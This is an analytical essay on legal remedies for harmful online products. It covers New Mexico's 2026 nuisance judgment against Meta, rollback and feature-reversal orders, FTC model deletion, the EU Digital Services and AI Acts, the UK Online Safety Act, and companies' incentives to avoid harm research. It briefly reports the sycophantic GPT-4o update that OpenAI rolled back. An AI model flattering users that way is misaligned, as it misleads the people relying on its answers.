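New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting the safety of its platforms. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. Earlier New Mexico public nuisance cases concerned things like a smoky junkyard and a leaking sewage plant.

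On August 6, 2026, Judge Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ruled in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. The judge used an analogy from Meta's lawyers, who had compared the company to a polluting factory. The platforms were the factory, posts and advertisements were its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation were the pollution. The pollution had reached schools, hospitals and the police, so it affected the public and not only the people who used the apps.

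Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated from a 2023 survey that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies don't definitively show that social media causes such harm. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. Meta didn't have to be the only or largest cause, as long as it had contributed substantially.

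Ward's estimate, like the trials of quitting, compares social media with no social media, and it covers TikTok and YouTube as well as Meta. A court can therefore declare a product a nuisance without learning whether an earlier version was better. It would need other evidence, such as a failed holdout test, to choose a version to restore.

### What the court ordered and refused

Meta has to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta* (Koch, 2026) reported that the state had asked for $953 million. An expert for the state had proposed a 15-year program, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer program would treat harms that don't exist yet. He reduced the amount further because other companies share the blame.

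Meta also has duties toward its users in New Mexico that last five years.

| Part of the product | Decision |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None for under-18s from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, except for messages from contacts and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden for under-18s unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time limit | 90 hours a month for under-18s, across Facebook and Instagram |
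| Contact with strangers | Adults can't message under-18s they aren't connected to, and Meta can't recommend under-18s' accounts to them |
| Chatbots | No romantic or sexualized conversations with under-18s |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No order |
| Recommendation algorithms | No order |
| Independent monitor | Refused |

The time limit is about three hours a day, so it will hardly affect most teenagers. But the top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spend at least 4 hours and 50 minutes a day on the platform and would have to cut their use by more than a third.

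Paragraph 145 of the judgment bans Meta from removing or weakening any of the minimum protections during the five years without the state's written agreement or a court order. This resembles Lubin and Gilbert's rule that a product's total effect must not get worse, but it applies to safeguards rather than outcomes, so Meta could keep every safeguard and still release a ranking model that made teenagers unhappier. Lubin argues that the ruling shows the need to judge companies' decisions by their outcomes, yet nearly all of the duties concern settings and procedures.

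An exception is the detection of new images of child sexual abuse. Meta has to report its current detection rate and improve it by at least 5% within five years. Even this target is ambiguous, because if Meta now detects 60% of such images, it might have to reach either 63% or 65%. Calculating the rate also requires an estimate of how many images Meta misses.

Paragraph 145 would also restrict a rollback. Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit, so an older version of Instagram might lack some of the safeguards the court now requires. Meta would have to add them to the old version before restoring it.

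### Vague requests and the refusal of a monitor

Biedscheid called the state's requests about algorithms "vague and aspirational" and compared granting them to putting the factory in receivership. The requests probably reflected testimony by Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms, that Meta could train its feed to pursue educational goals or well-being. That may be a good idea, but it is hard to write as an order because nobody can say how much well-being is enough to comply.

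A rollback order can specify exactly what a company has to do. It can require engineers to restore, by June 1, a version whose files have a particular hash, and an auditor can check the result. In 2018 a US federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a reasonable data security program, because the order didn't identify any specific act that the company had to do or stop doing. Federal injunctions also have to describe what they require without referring the reader to another document, and a hash is short enough to print in the order.

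The judge had similar objections to a monitor. The state wanted Meta to pay for a Child Safety Monitor for at least five years, with authority to investigate the company's internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish its findings (Fortune, 2026). *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a Meta compliance executive testified that a monitor would slow the development of new safety features. Biedscheid refused for a different reason. A factory monitor measures pollutants against a set limit, but this monitor would also have decided what to measure and what level was acceptable.

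The factory analogy would fit well if an evaluator only had to find out whether the rate of positive depression screens had risen by more than half a percentage point. But the court would have to set the measure and the margin itself. The 2025 monitoring plan, which has no margin, would be open to the same objection as the state's request. Biedscheid left open the possibility of a monitor or special master if one specific requirement keeps causing disputes. For now, Meta reports on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can ask any agency to check.

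The judgment doesn't order or discuss a holdout, although Lubin testified for the state about remedies. It also doesn't show whether the state had asked for one in the proposed findings it filed on June 12. Meta complained that this filing contained new arguments and violated its right to due process. According to MLex's *New Mexico AG defends post-trial submission in social media harm case* (2026), the state replied that it had changed some terms to follow the judge's guidance and that the trial evidence supported them. Anyone who wants a court to order a holdout or a rollback should probably present the full design at trial, where the company can challenge the measure, the margin and the choice of version.

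### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service can't be treated as the publisher or speaker of what other people post on it. If someone posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor generally can't sue Meta for publishing it. Judge Biedscheid ruled that this didn't protect Meta from the nuisance claim, which concerned the design of its platforms. The judge relied on cases such as *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving.

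Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, reports that, as a remedy, the attorney general wanted Meta to remove autoplay and infinite scroll. Judge Biedscheid agreed that these features and algorithmic recommendations helped make the apps addictive, but found that they directly affect how people see other users' posts, so changing them might violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment. The judge was willing to restrict notifications and like counts because they have less to do with the posts themselves.

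Lubin thinks the judge could have gone further, since the ruling explains forcefully why Section 230 doesn't prevent a remedy. The judge's restraint is in some tension with that reasoning but compatible with it, because a court can hold a company responsible for what its feed does to people and still hesitate to tell it how to arrange the feed.

A rollback of the whole product would replace the ranking model, so a judge who followed this reasoning would probably refuse to order that part. The video app's owner could argue that the court was forcing it to rank videos in a way it had since rejected. The state could answer that the court's order favored no opinion and that the company had designed the old version itself.

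It isn't clear who would win a free-speech challenge to a rollback order. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own rules about content. The Court left open whether this is also true when an algorithm responds only to users' behavior. A video app's model that predicts what people will watch might be such an algorithm.

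A rollback order has to survive both defenses, but the two can conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another case that Biedscheid cited, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect them. A company that insists its ranking is its own speech therefore strengthens its First Amendment argument but weakens its Section 230 argument.

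If a court treated the rollback as a restriction unrelated to the content of the videos, the state would generally have to show that the order served an important interest and didn't burden much more speech than necessary. A rollback could fail the second requirement, because undoing 26 releases when one may have caused the harm looks excessive. The state would have a stronger case if it could show that the company had looked for the cause and failed to find it, and if the order let the company release any other version that had passed the same test.

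### One company and one state

Judge Biedscheid also worried about competition, predicting that strict age checks on Meta alone would push users to its competitors. Autoplay and infinite scroll are common across the industry, but Meta was the only company before the court. In a 2024 Pew survey that Meta put into evidence, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram.

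A platform that had to return to a six-month-old version would face the same risk. If teenagers left for an app that was worse for them, the rollback could increase the total harm even though the restored version was safer. Some orders against a single company may still be justified, and the 90-hour limit applies only to Meta. But the risk favors giving the power to a legislature or regulator that can impose the same rule on every company. At the end of the trial, Biedscheid said, "I am not a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one," as quoted by News From The States.

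Another problem is that a state court's orders cover only one state. Even identifying which users are in New Mexico may be difficult, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. If an evaluator split them evenly between two versions and a fifth answered the survey, each group would have about 19,500 responses. With the formula and 10% baseline used for the video app, that is enough to reliably rule out only harms of about 0.9 percentage points or more. A court in a small state would have to accept a wider margin or rely on tests that included people elsewhere.

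Meta said it would appeal. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if the company posts a bond, so the duties could end well after 2031. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, which may interpret their nuisance laws differently. New Mexico won a separate $25 billion penalty in October 2026 over Meta's handling of user data. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that an appeal may reduce that penalty.

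New Mexico is now asking lawmakers to act. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the case by the New Mexico Department of Justice, recommends an age verification law, an overhaul of consumer protection, and action by Congress and other states. None of its recommendations mentions testing whole products or returning to an earlier version.

### What a company can agree to

In a settlement, a company can accept terms that a judge might hesitate to impose. On August 26, 2026, eight days after a federal trial began in California, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that courts can enforce the settlement's limits on young people's use. According to News From The States, the limits include a daily time limit, automatic pauses and a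 block from midnight to 6 a.m., and most must last at least ten years. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* notes that the settlement leaves open claims by injured people and school districts.

The settlement also addresses the problem of burdening one competitor. Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar settlements and make similar changes, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Meta will tighten teenagers' daily limits further only if TikTok and YouTube do the same. A settlement could make a rollback duty conditional in the same way, for example by requiring quarterly tests at once but rollbacks only after the largest competitors had accepted the same trigger, though every company might then wait for the others to accept first.

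Advocates often compare these cases with those against tobacco companies. In 1998, the four largest American cigarette manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. They also accepted limits on advertising, including a ban on cartoon characters and most billboards, and funded a foundation to discourage young people from smoking. States then passed laws requiring manufacturers outside the agreement to put money aside for future claims, partly to stop them from undercutting the companies that had signed.

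The tobacco cases also show that a court order can take 11 years to carry out, a delay that would make a rollback order useless. In 2006 a federal judge found that cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish corrective statements. After years of appeals, partly over whether the wording violated the companies' free speech rights, the first statements appeared in late 2017.

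The opioid settlements placed more requirements on how companies operate. In 2022, Johnson & Johnson and three large drug distributors completed settlements worth up to $26 billion. Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids, and the distributors agreed to send their shipping data to a central clearinghouse that could reveal suspicious orders. The clearinghouse is a useful precedent for holdouts because it makes companies produce evidence about a harm that no single company or pharmacy could see.

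Nuisance claims against opioid companies did not always succeed. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it ruled that the state's nuisance law didn't cover making and selling a lawful product. Biedscheid relied on decisions from more receptive courts. A California appeals court had approved a fund to remove lead paint from homes, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that West Virginia law allows such funds in an opioid case.

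None of these settlements restored an earlier product. Cigarette companies had no safe earlier cigarette to return to, so the remedies dealt with advertising, distribution and the cost of treatment. The settlements support the idea that a court can supervise an industry for years, but they are weak precedents for ordering a company to supply a particular version of its product.

### Orders to delete a model

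The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which owned the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

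These orders show that an agency can make a company remove a model from a product, but they don't require the company to restore an earlier one. The company can train a new model on data it is entitled to use, go back to an older model or drop the feature. The FTC was also taking away something the companies had gained by breaking the rules, and it didn't have to show that the model made anyone ill. It wouldn't have this reason to act against a feed trained on lawfully collected viewing data, even if the feed were very harmful.

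Deletion can also make a rollback impossible. If an agency made the video app delete version 39's ranking model and every older model trained on the same data, the company might have no version 13 left to restore. Investigators could then no longer compare the two versions. When the harm comes from what a model does, taking the model out of use and keeping a sealed copy makes more sense.

The FTC might be able to order a rollback under its general power to stop unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Users can't easily avoid a slow harm they don't know about, which helps the agency's case. But the agency would have to show that the injury was substantial and outweighed the benefits of all 26 releases. It would also have to show that restoring the old version was reasonably related to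 stopping the practice.

### The European Union's Digital Services Act

European regulators have a more direct route, because the Digital Services Act makes very large platforms responsible for the risks their design creates. Platforms must assess these risks every year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 then requires them to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Its examples include changing a service's design, and testing and adapting its recommendation system. Returning to an earlier ranking model could easily be such a measure. The duties cover a chatbot only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine.

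The European Commission can enforce these duties by deciding that a company has broken the law, ordering it to comply, and fining it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. If the matter is urgent because users could suffer serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures after finding that a violation is likely, and it can renew them when they expire.

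The TikTok Lite case shows how quickly pressure from the European Commission can lead a platform to withdraw a feature. In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On April 22 the Commission opened a case, alleging that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks beforehand, especially the risk of addiction among children. It also said it intended to suspend the rewards program as an interim measure. TikTok voluntarily suspended the program two days later.

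TikTok promised to withdraw the program from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding on August 5, 105 days after the case opened. TikTok also promised not to launch another program that would get around the withdrawal. A rollback order would need to ban such replacements too.

But this was a feature reversal, not a rollback. The program was new, TikTok could switch it off without touching the rest of the app, and everyone knew what to remove. The Commission also didn't measure any harm. It acted because the company hadn't done its risk assessment, which is much quicker to establish than an increase in depression. If the law required companies to run holdouts, a regulator could similarly act as soon as a company failed to run one, without first having to establish a slow harm.

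The Commission is more willing than Biedscheid to address a feed's basic design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act by not doing enough about the addictive effects of its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. EU law also protects free expression, but it has no equivalent of Section 230 that would prevent a regulator from ordering changes to a recommendation system. Any measures the Commission orders must still be proportionate, so TikTok could argue, as an American company would, that undoing months of harmless releases goes too far.

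### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is closer to product safety law. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system and finds that it breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. National authorities can order similar steps, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. Only correction would leave users with a working product, and restoring an earlier version that complied with the rules would seem to count as correction.

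But most feeds and general chatbots are not on the act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommendation systems of very large social media platforms, but the final law left them out. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices.

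General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. These began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was set to begin a year later. Companies whose models were already on the market have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If its evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, which can include negative effects on public health, it can also require the company to reduce that risk.

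This power might have covered a case like the sycophantic GPT-4o update if OpenAI had refused to reverse it. The Commission could have argued that restoring the previous model would reduce the risk. But it would have had to evaluate the model first, and OpenAI finished its own rollback within five days, so the power is better suited to a harm that lasts for months.

### The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

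Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can require a company to take specific steps if it breaks its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can also fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to restrict access to the service. The duties mostly concern illegal content and content that is harmful to children, though companies also have to consider features such as autoplay that affect how much children use a service. Ofcom could perhaps order a return to an earlier ranking model that had shown children less material about self-harm. It would have more trouble ordering a rollback if each video was acceptable and only their combined effect was harmful.

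The act also requires a new risk assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation. Returning to a version from six months ago is a significant change, so the company might have to assess the rollback first. This precaution is sensible, but a company could use it to delay the rollback. A company subject to a rollback rule could avoid the problem by assessing each possible target version in advance.

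### Which powers could cover a rollback?

The aircraft directive expressly required airlines to return to an older version, L103+. None of the powers discussed here expressly requires the same for a feed or chatbot.

| Power | What it expressly allows | Could it include a rollback? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico nuisance law | Orders to end a harm that is happening or highly probable | Possibly, though Biedscheid refused to change the ranking algorithm |
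| FTC Act | Orders to stop unfair or deceptive practices | Possibly, if the terms are specific and closely related to the practice |
| Digital Services Act | Interim measures, binding promises and orders to comply | Probably, as a way to reduce a risk |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Correction, disabling, withdrawal and recall | Probably, as a correction, but most feeds aren't covered |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal and recall | Possibly, as risk reduction |
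| Online Safety Act | Steps to comply with a duty | Possibly, if the older version reduces a risk the act covers |
| Court-approved settlement | Whatever lawful terms the parties agree on | Yes, if the company consents |

In the United States, a settlement is the most realistic route for now, because the company's agreement to a rollback rule largely removes the free speech dispute. In the EU, regulators can probably order a rollback under the Digital Services Act. A rule that explicitly names rollback would still help them, since without one a company could spend months disputing whether they have that power while people keep using the harmful version.

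### What an enforceable order would need

A court that waits until its final judgment to name the version to restore may be too late. New Mexico's case took two years and eight months from complaint to judgment. In that time the video app would have released about 139 versions, and any version that had passed a test before the lawsuit would be long out of date. It would be better for the court to approve the trigger and the definition of "last tested" once, in a standing order. When a version fails a test, the evaluator would use the definition to identify the version to restore, and the court would issue a short supplementary order with its hash.

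For the video app, the two orders together might contain these terms:

| Term | Example | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outside evaluator shows with 95% confidence that positive depression screens have risen by more than 0.5 points compared with the holdout | Vague goals, like those Biedscheid rejected |
| Target | Version 13, identified by its hash, plus current security fixes and every safeguard the law requires | Bringing back an old danger |
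| Scope | All users in the area the court or regulator covers, with no option to stay on version 39 | Leaving the heaviest users on the harmful version |
| Deadline | Start within 14 days and finish within 30, with a pause if the old version crashes or exposes private data | Endless delay, or a rushed reversal like Knight Capital's |
| Ban on reissue | No release made after version 13 may return, under any name, until a version containing it passes a test | Calling version 39's model version 40 |
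| Evidence | The company keeps working copies, version logs and the holdout, and the evaluator surveys users again after 13 weeks | Not knowing whether the rollback helped |
| Exit | The order ends when a newer version passes, and the company may ask for a test at any time | Being stuck on old software, as A320 operators were for seven months |
| Penalty | A fixed sum for each day after the deadline | Making it cheaper to ignore the order |

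The deadlines and the penalty are judgment calls that a regulator would have to adjust to the severity of the harm. The ban on reissue is the strictest term, but the company can shorten the ban by testing the releases it values most in a new version.

The court also has to decide whether to suspend the rollback during an appeal. A suspension protects the company from losing months of work over a ruling that a higher court may overturn, but two years of appeals would mean about 100 more weekly releases on top of version 39. A reasonable compromise would be to suspend the rollback only if the company keeps the holdout running and repeats the survey every quarter. If the gap between the groups kept growing, the state could ask the court to end the suspension.

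## When is a rollback the wrong order, and what are the alternatives?

A precise, enforceable court order to roll back a product can still make people worse off, because the old version may be more dangerous than the new one. Returning the video app from version 39 to version 13 removes 26 releases, which probably include the cause of the harm but also include half a year of repairs.

### How an old version brings back old harms

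Suppose version 22 closed a security hole that let outsiders read private messages. Attackers can compare the phone apps from before and after the repair to work out where the hole was. By September they would know more about it than they did in March, so version 13 would be less safe after a rollback than when it was first in use.

A rollback also removes safety features. In the example, version 20 may have stopped strangers from messaging children. Other features are legally required. JURIST reports that Meta's 2026 settlement with the states requires the company to offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalized, hide like counts by default and restrict some filters that alter people's appearance. A version of Instagram without these settings would violate the settlement as soon as Meta restored it.

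A changed connection to another organization is harder to notice. Suppose the app sends urgent reports of suicidal posts to a crisis service, which moved to a new address in July. Version 13 would send the reports to the old address, where nobody would read them. Videos would still play normally, and no user would see an error. Before a rollback, engineers should list every outside service that version 13 contacts and send each one a test message.

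### Why many devices refuse older software

Phones and other devices often have downgrade protection, which stops them from installing or starting older software. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, this guards against an attacker who has broken into a phone but may lose control when it restarts. Without it, the attacker could install an older version of Android with a known hole, restart the phone and use the hole to break in permanently, then block all further updates. A protected phone keeps a record of the newest version it has had, in storage that reveals tampering, and won't start anything older.

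Checking the manufacturer's signature doesn't prevent this attack, because the old version is genuine. The phone also can't distinguish a rollback ordered by a judge from one attempted by a thief.

Google introduced this protection with Android Oreo and made it compulsory for phones that launched with the next version, Pie, according to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*. Programs that download updates need a similar check. The Update Framework's *Security*, which describes a widely used design for such programs, counts an update system as secure only if it finds the latest updates promptly and downloads the correct files. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-29173* (2022), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a faulty check in one program based on that design. An attacker could make the program install software older than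 the versions it already had a record of, including versions with known vulnerabilities.

A rollback rule can coexist with downgrade protection if the device tracks security separately from the version number. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a "security counter" for small devices. The manufacturer raises this counter only when a release fixes a security flaw. If the video app used one, the counter might be 4 in version 13 and rise to 5 in version 22. A phone that had run version 39 would then reject versions 13 to 21 but accept version 26. To bring back version 13, the company would have to add the security fix from version 22 and raise the counter to 5.

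This mechanism has its own drawbacks. Some chips store the minimum version in fuses that nobody can reset. Copperhead, which makes a security-focused version of Android, reports that manufacturers hesitate to raise the minimum version, partly because they may want to test older releases. MITRE's *MID-030* warns that an attacker who can fake the record and raise the number could leave a device unable to run, and it advises designers to consider whether the protection suits their product.

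None of this applies to the ranking model, which runs on the company's own computers. The company can load March's model whenever it likes. That makes many rollbacks possible, but it also means no mechanism will stop engineers from restoring a dangerous version by mistake.

### Old behavior with new repairs

One compromise is to keep the repairs and remove only the disputed changes. Engineers can add the later security fixes and safety features to version 13, or remove the suspected changes from version 39. Starting from version 13 makes more sense if nobody knows the cause, because the result stays close to a version that passed. If the cause is known, starting from version 39 is easier because its code already works with current data.

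Either way, the result is a new version, which the company should call version 40. Suppose six of the 26 releases were repairs or safety features. Version 40 would contain version 13 and those six releases without the other 20, a combination that no user has had. Keeping or dropping each of the 26 releases gives about 67 million combinations, so the company can't have tested them all in advance.

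The untested combination can fail if a restored feature depends on something that is missing. For example, the block on strangers' messages might depend on a model that estimates users' ages, which the company added in version 18 as part of a different feature. If engineers restore the block without the model, the block may treat every child as an adult. They would have to restore the model too, and anything it depends on.

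Adding to version 13 can also change the result that made it attractive. Fixing a hole in how the app stores passwords is very unlikely to affect anyone's mood, so it seems reasonable to treat the repaired version as having passed the test too. But a daily time limit or a new rule about messages changes how people spend their time. Such a change will probably help, but version 13's test provides no evidence about it. The evaluator should treat a version with such additions as provisional and measure its effects during a gradual return.

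An order also has to describe version 40 correctly. Adding even one repair to version 13 changes its hash, so an auditor who expected the original hash would conclude that the company had restored the wrong software. The order can identify the starting point by version 13's hash, list the permitted additions, and require a new hash for the finished version. Similarly, airlines that removed L104 from the A320 had to install L103+, not the older L103, which EASA had barred from the A320neo family in 2022.

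### A worked choice

Suppose version 39 causes 2,000 more cases of harm a week than a fully repaired version would. A case might be one person bullied in the app. Engineers need six weeks to finish the repair and one week to restore version 13. Suppose also that they can do both jobs at once, that users stay on version 39 until either job is finished, and that the repair works completely.

| Choice | Week 1 | Weeks 2 to 6 | Extra cases in total |
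|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the repair | 2,000 | 5 × 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Roll back, if version 13 causes 1,500 extra cases a week | 2,000 | 5 × 1,500 | 9,500 |
| Roll back, if version 13 causes 2,500 extra cases a week | 2,000 | 5 × 2,500 | 14,500 |

The rollback prevents 2,500 cases if version 13 is safer and adds 2,500 if it isn't. In general, the number of cases prevented or added is the weekly difference between the two versions multiplied by the number of weeks between the rollback and the repair, so a faster rollback increases whichever effect it has.

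Usually nobody knows version 13's true rate. If there is a one-in-four chance that it causes 2,500 cases a week and a three-in-four chance that it causes 1,500, the rollback prevents 1,250 cases on average. With these numbers, the rollback is worth doing as long as version 13 is more likely than not to be the safer version. A version that nobody has tested for harm might not meet even that requirement.

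The assumption that engineers can work on the rollback and the repair at the same time is important. If the rollback takes people away from the repair and delays it by two weeks, the total rises to 12,500 cases even when version 13 is safer, which is more than waiting for the repair would cause. But a repair may also run late for other reasons. If it takes twelve weeks instead of six, the rollback prevents 5,500 cases, so it partly protects users in case engineers have underestimated the repair time.

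Adding up cases also assumes that they are equally bad. Suppose all of version 39's 2,000 cases are bullying, while version 13's 1,500 consist of 1,400 cases of bullying and 100 in which an adult stranger contacts a child. The rollback still reduces the total, but it leads to 600 fewer cases of bullying and 100 more of strangers contacting children. It is therefore the wrong choice for anyone who thinks that such a contact is more than six times as bad as a case of bullying, as many people would. A regulator should publish its weights before it sees the numbers, for the same reason that it should fix the harm margin in advance.

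This kind of arithmetic works best for harms that stop when their cause stops. People who became depressed on version 39 may stay depressed for months after they leave it, so the benefits of any remedy would arrive later and be harder to count.

### Other orders a regulator could make

| Order | Evidence that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feature reversal | An experiment that links the harm to one feature | Achieves little if the company picks the wrong feature |
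| Reversal for one age group or country | Separate results that show harm in that group and rule it out elsewhere | Misses people whose age or location the company has wrong |
| Freeze on new releases | An inconclusive test, or a steady decline that is still within the margin | Leaves the present harm in place |
| Forward fix with a deadline | A known cause and a quick way to check the repair | The repair may be late or may not work |
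| Rollback | A failed test of the whole product, an unknown cause and good evidence for an earlier version | Removes good releases along with bad ones |
| Suspension | Severe harm and no version known to be acceptable | Users lose the product and may move to something worse |

A **feature reversal** is usually the best choice when the cause is known, but the company has to be fairly sure. Suppose that turning off autoplay takes a week and would halve the harm if autoplay is responsible. There would then be 7,000 cases in total, compared with 9,500 from a rollback to the safer version 13. If autoplay isn't responsible, there would be 12,000. The feature reversal therefore leads to fewer cases on average only if the chance that autoplay is responsible exceeds 50%. An experiment that gave autoplay to random users and measured harm could justify that much confidence, but an engineer's hunch about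 one release out of 26 usually couldn't.

**Reversing a product for one group** makes sense if the harm is concentrated in that group. Suppose 30% of the video app's users are under 16, and version 39 raises positive depression screens by 3 points among them and not at all among everyone else. The average increase is then 0.9 points, the same as in September's test. With 62,000 answers from each group of users, the range would be about 2.5 to 3.5 points for under-16s and about −0.3 to +0.3 for everyone else. The evaluator could conclude that the younger users were being harmed and that the others weren't being harmed by more than the margin. The company could then roll back three million accounts instead of ten million.

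A non-significant result among older users wouldn't justify leaving them on version 39, because too few of them might have answered for an effect to show.

An age-based order also depends on knowing users' ages. If a fifth of those three million children had registered as adults, 600,000 would stay on version 39. Rolling back in one country avoids this problem and suits a harm with a local cause, such as a live video feature that becomes dangerous during a war. But countries differ in many ways, so an evaluator should want randomized groups within the country before attributing unhappiness there to the product.

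In a **freeze**, the company stops releasing new features while the evaluator runs a larger survey, so that the survey measures one product rather than thirteen weekly versions of it. A freeze fits an inconclusive result such as the June test of version 26, which gave a range of −0.1 to +0.9 points. It is a poor response to a clear failure, because it does nothing for people who are already being harmed. The freeze would have to allow security repairs and the routine retraining of the ranking model. It should also have an end date, because otherwise a company with an inconclusive result could be worse off than one that had failed.

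A **forward fix with a deadline** lets the company keep its good releases, and it can be faster than a rollback when engineers understand the fault. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before it had finished restoring the old model. But it is hard to know whether a fix has worked. If the company releases it after six weeks, a questionnaire about the past two weeks can't measure its effect before week eight, and a slow harm would take much longer to fade. The order should therefore specify an early sign that the evaluator can check, such as reports of bullying, and still require the full test later.

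The order also needs a clear starting date. PPC Land reports that the deadlines in Meta's settlement run from the first business day after the court entered the judgment, which was August 27, 2026. If a rollback follows automatically when the deadline passes, the company has to prepare it while working on the repair. That costs more, but without a prepared rollback, the regulator would again have to choose between waiting and rolling back in week six.

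**Suspension** means shutting down a feature or a whole product until the company can show that it is safe. It may be right for a few hours when harm grows by the minute, as it did at Knight Capital, or for longer when every earlier version has the same fault. The case for suspension depends on what people would do without the product, so trials in which people quit the product are more useful here than a holdout.

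In the worked example, suspending the app after a week would be no better than returning to the safer version 13 if its users then suffered 1,500 extra cases of harm a week on other apps. Users would also lose what they valued about the app, including conversations with friends who aren't on another service. The small effects of quitting are averages, so some people are probably better off with the product than without it.

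### Would companies stop looking for harm?

If a bad test result can trigger an expensive order, companies have a reason to avoid bad results. They can do that by improving the product, but other ways may be cheaper. A company could run fewer tests, choose measures that rarely change, or ask its researchers not to keep written records. If it knows that users are surveyed at the end of March and again in June, it could launch its most doubtful release on April 1 and withdraw it shortly before the June survey.

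Companies that think they are likely to fail a test have the most to gain from skipping it. Suppose failing would lead to a rollback that costs $50 million. Taking the test then has an expected cost of $10 million for a company that sees a 20% chance of failing, and $45 million for one that sees a 90% chance. A $20 million fine for skipping the test would persuade the first company to take it, but the second would still expect to save money by paying the fine.

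There seems to be no good study of whether a legal duty to disclose harm makes companies do less research into it. The best-documented case concerns a leak. In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Meta research that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked. In it, 32% of teenage girls reported that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to senior executives that the events had made him consider changing Meta's approach to research on social issues. The email became public through New Mexico's lawsuit. *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, an article from The Verge reposted by Digitpatrox, describes the discussion that followed.

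Zuckerberg said that Apple didn't seem to study such problems and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them." He thought YouTube, Twitter and Snap also did less than Meta. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026) objects that Apple isn't in the social media business. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't change the incentive, because Meta got worse publicity for studying a problem than its competitors got for not studying it.

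Two executives replied that the research should continue. One of them, Javier Olivan, called it the responsible thing to do but suggested limiting it to areas where Meta already saw some clear correlation between its products and the problem. That would save money but tend to miss harm that nobody had noticed yet. Another executive, Guy Rosen, set out a range of options, the most extreme of which was to disband the teams that studied sensitive topics and hire outsiders when necessary. The executives chose to put the teams under central control, which would make it easier to restrict access to their work. Meta says it has continued to do research and has used it to improve its products.

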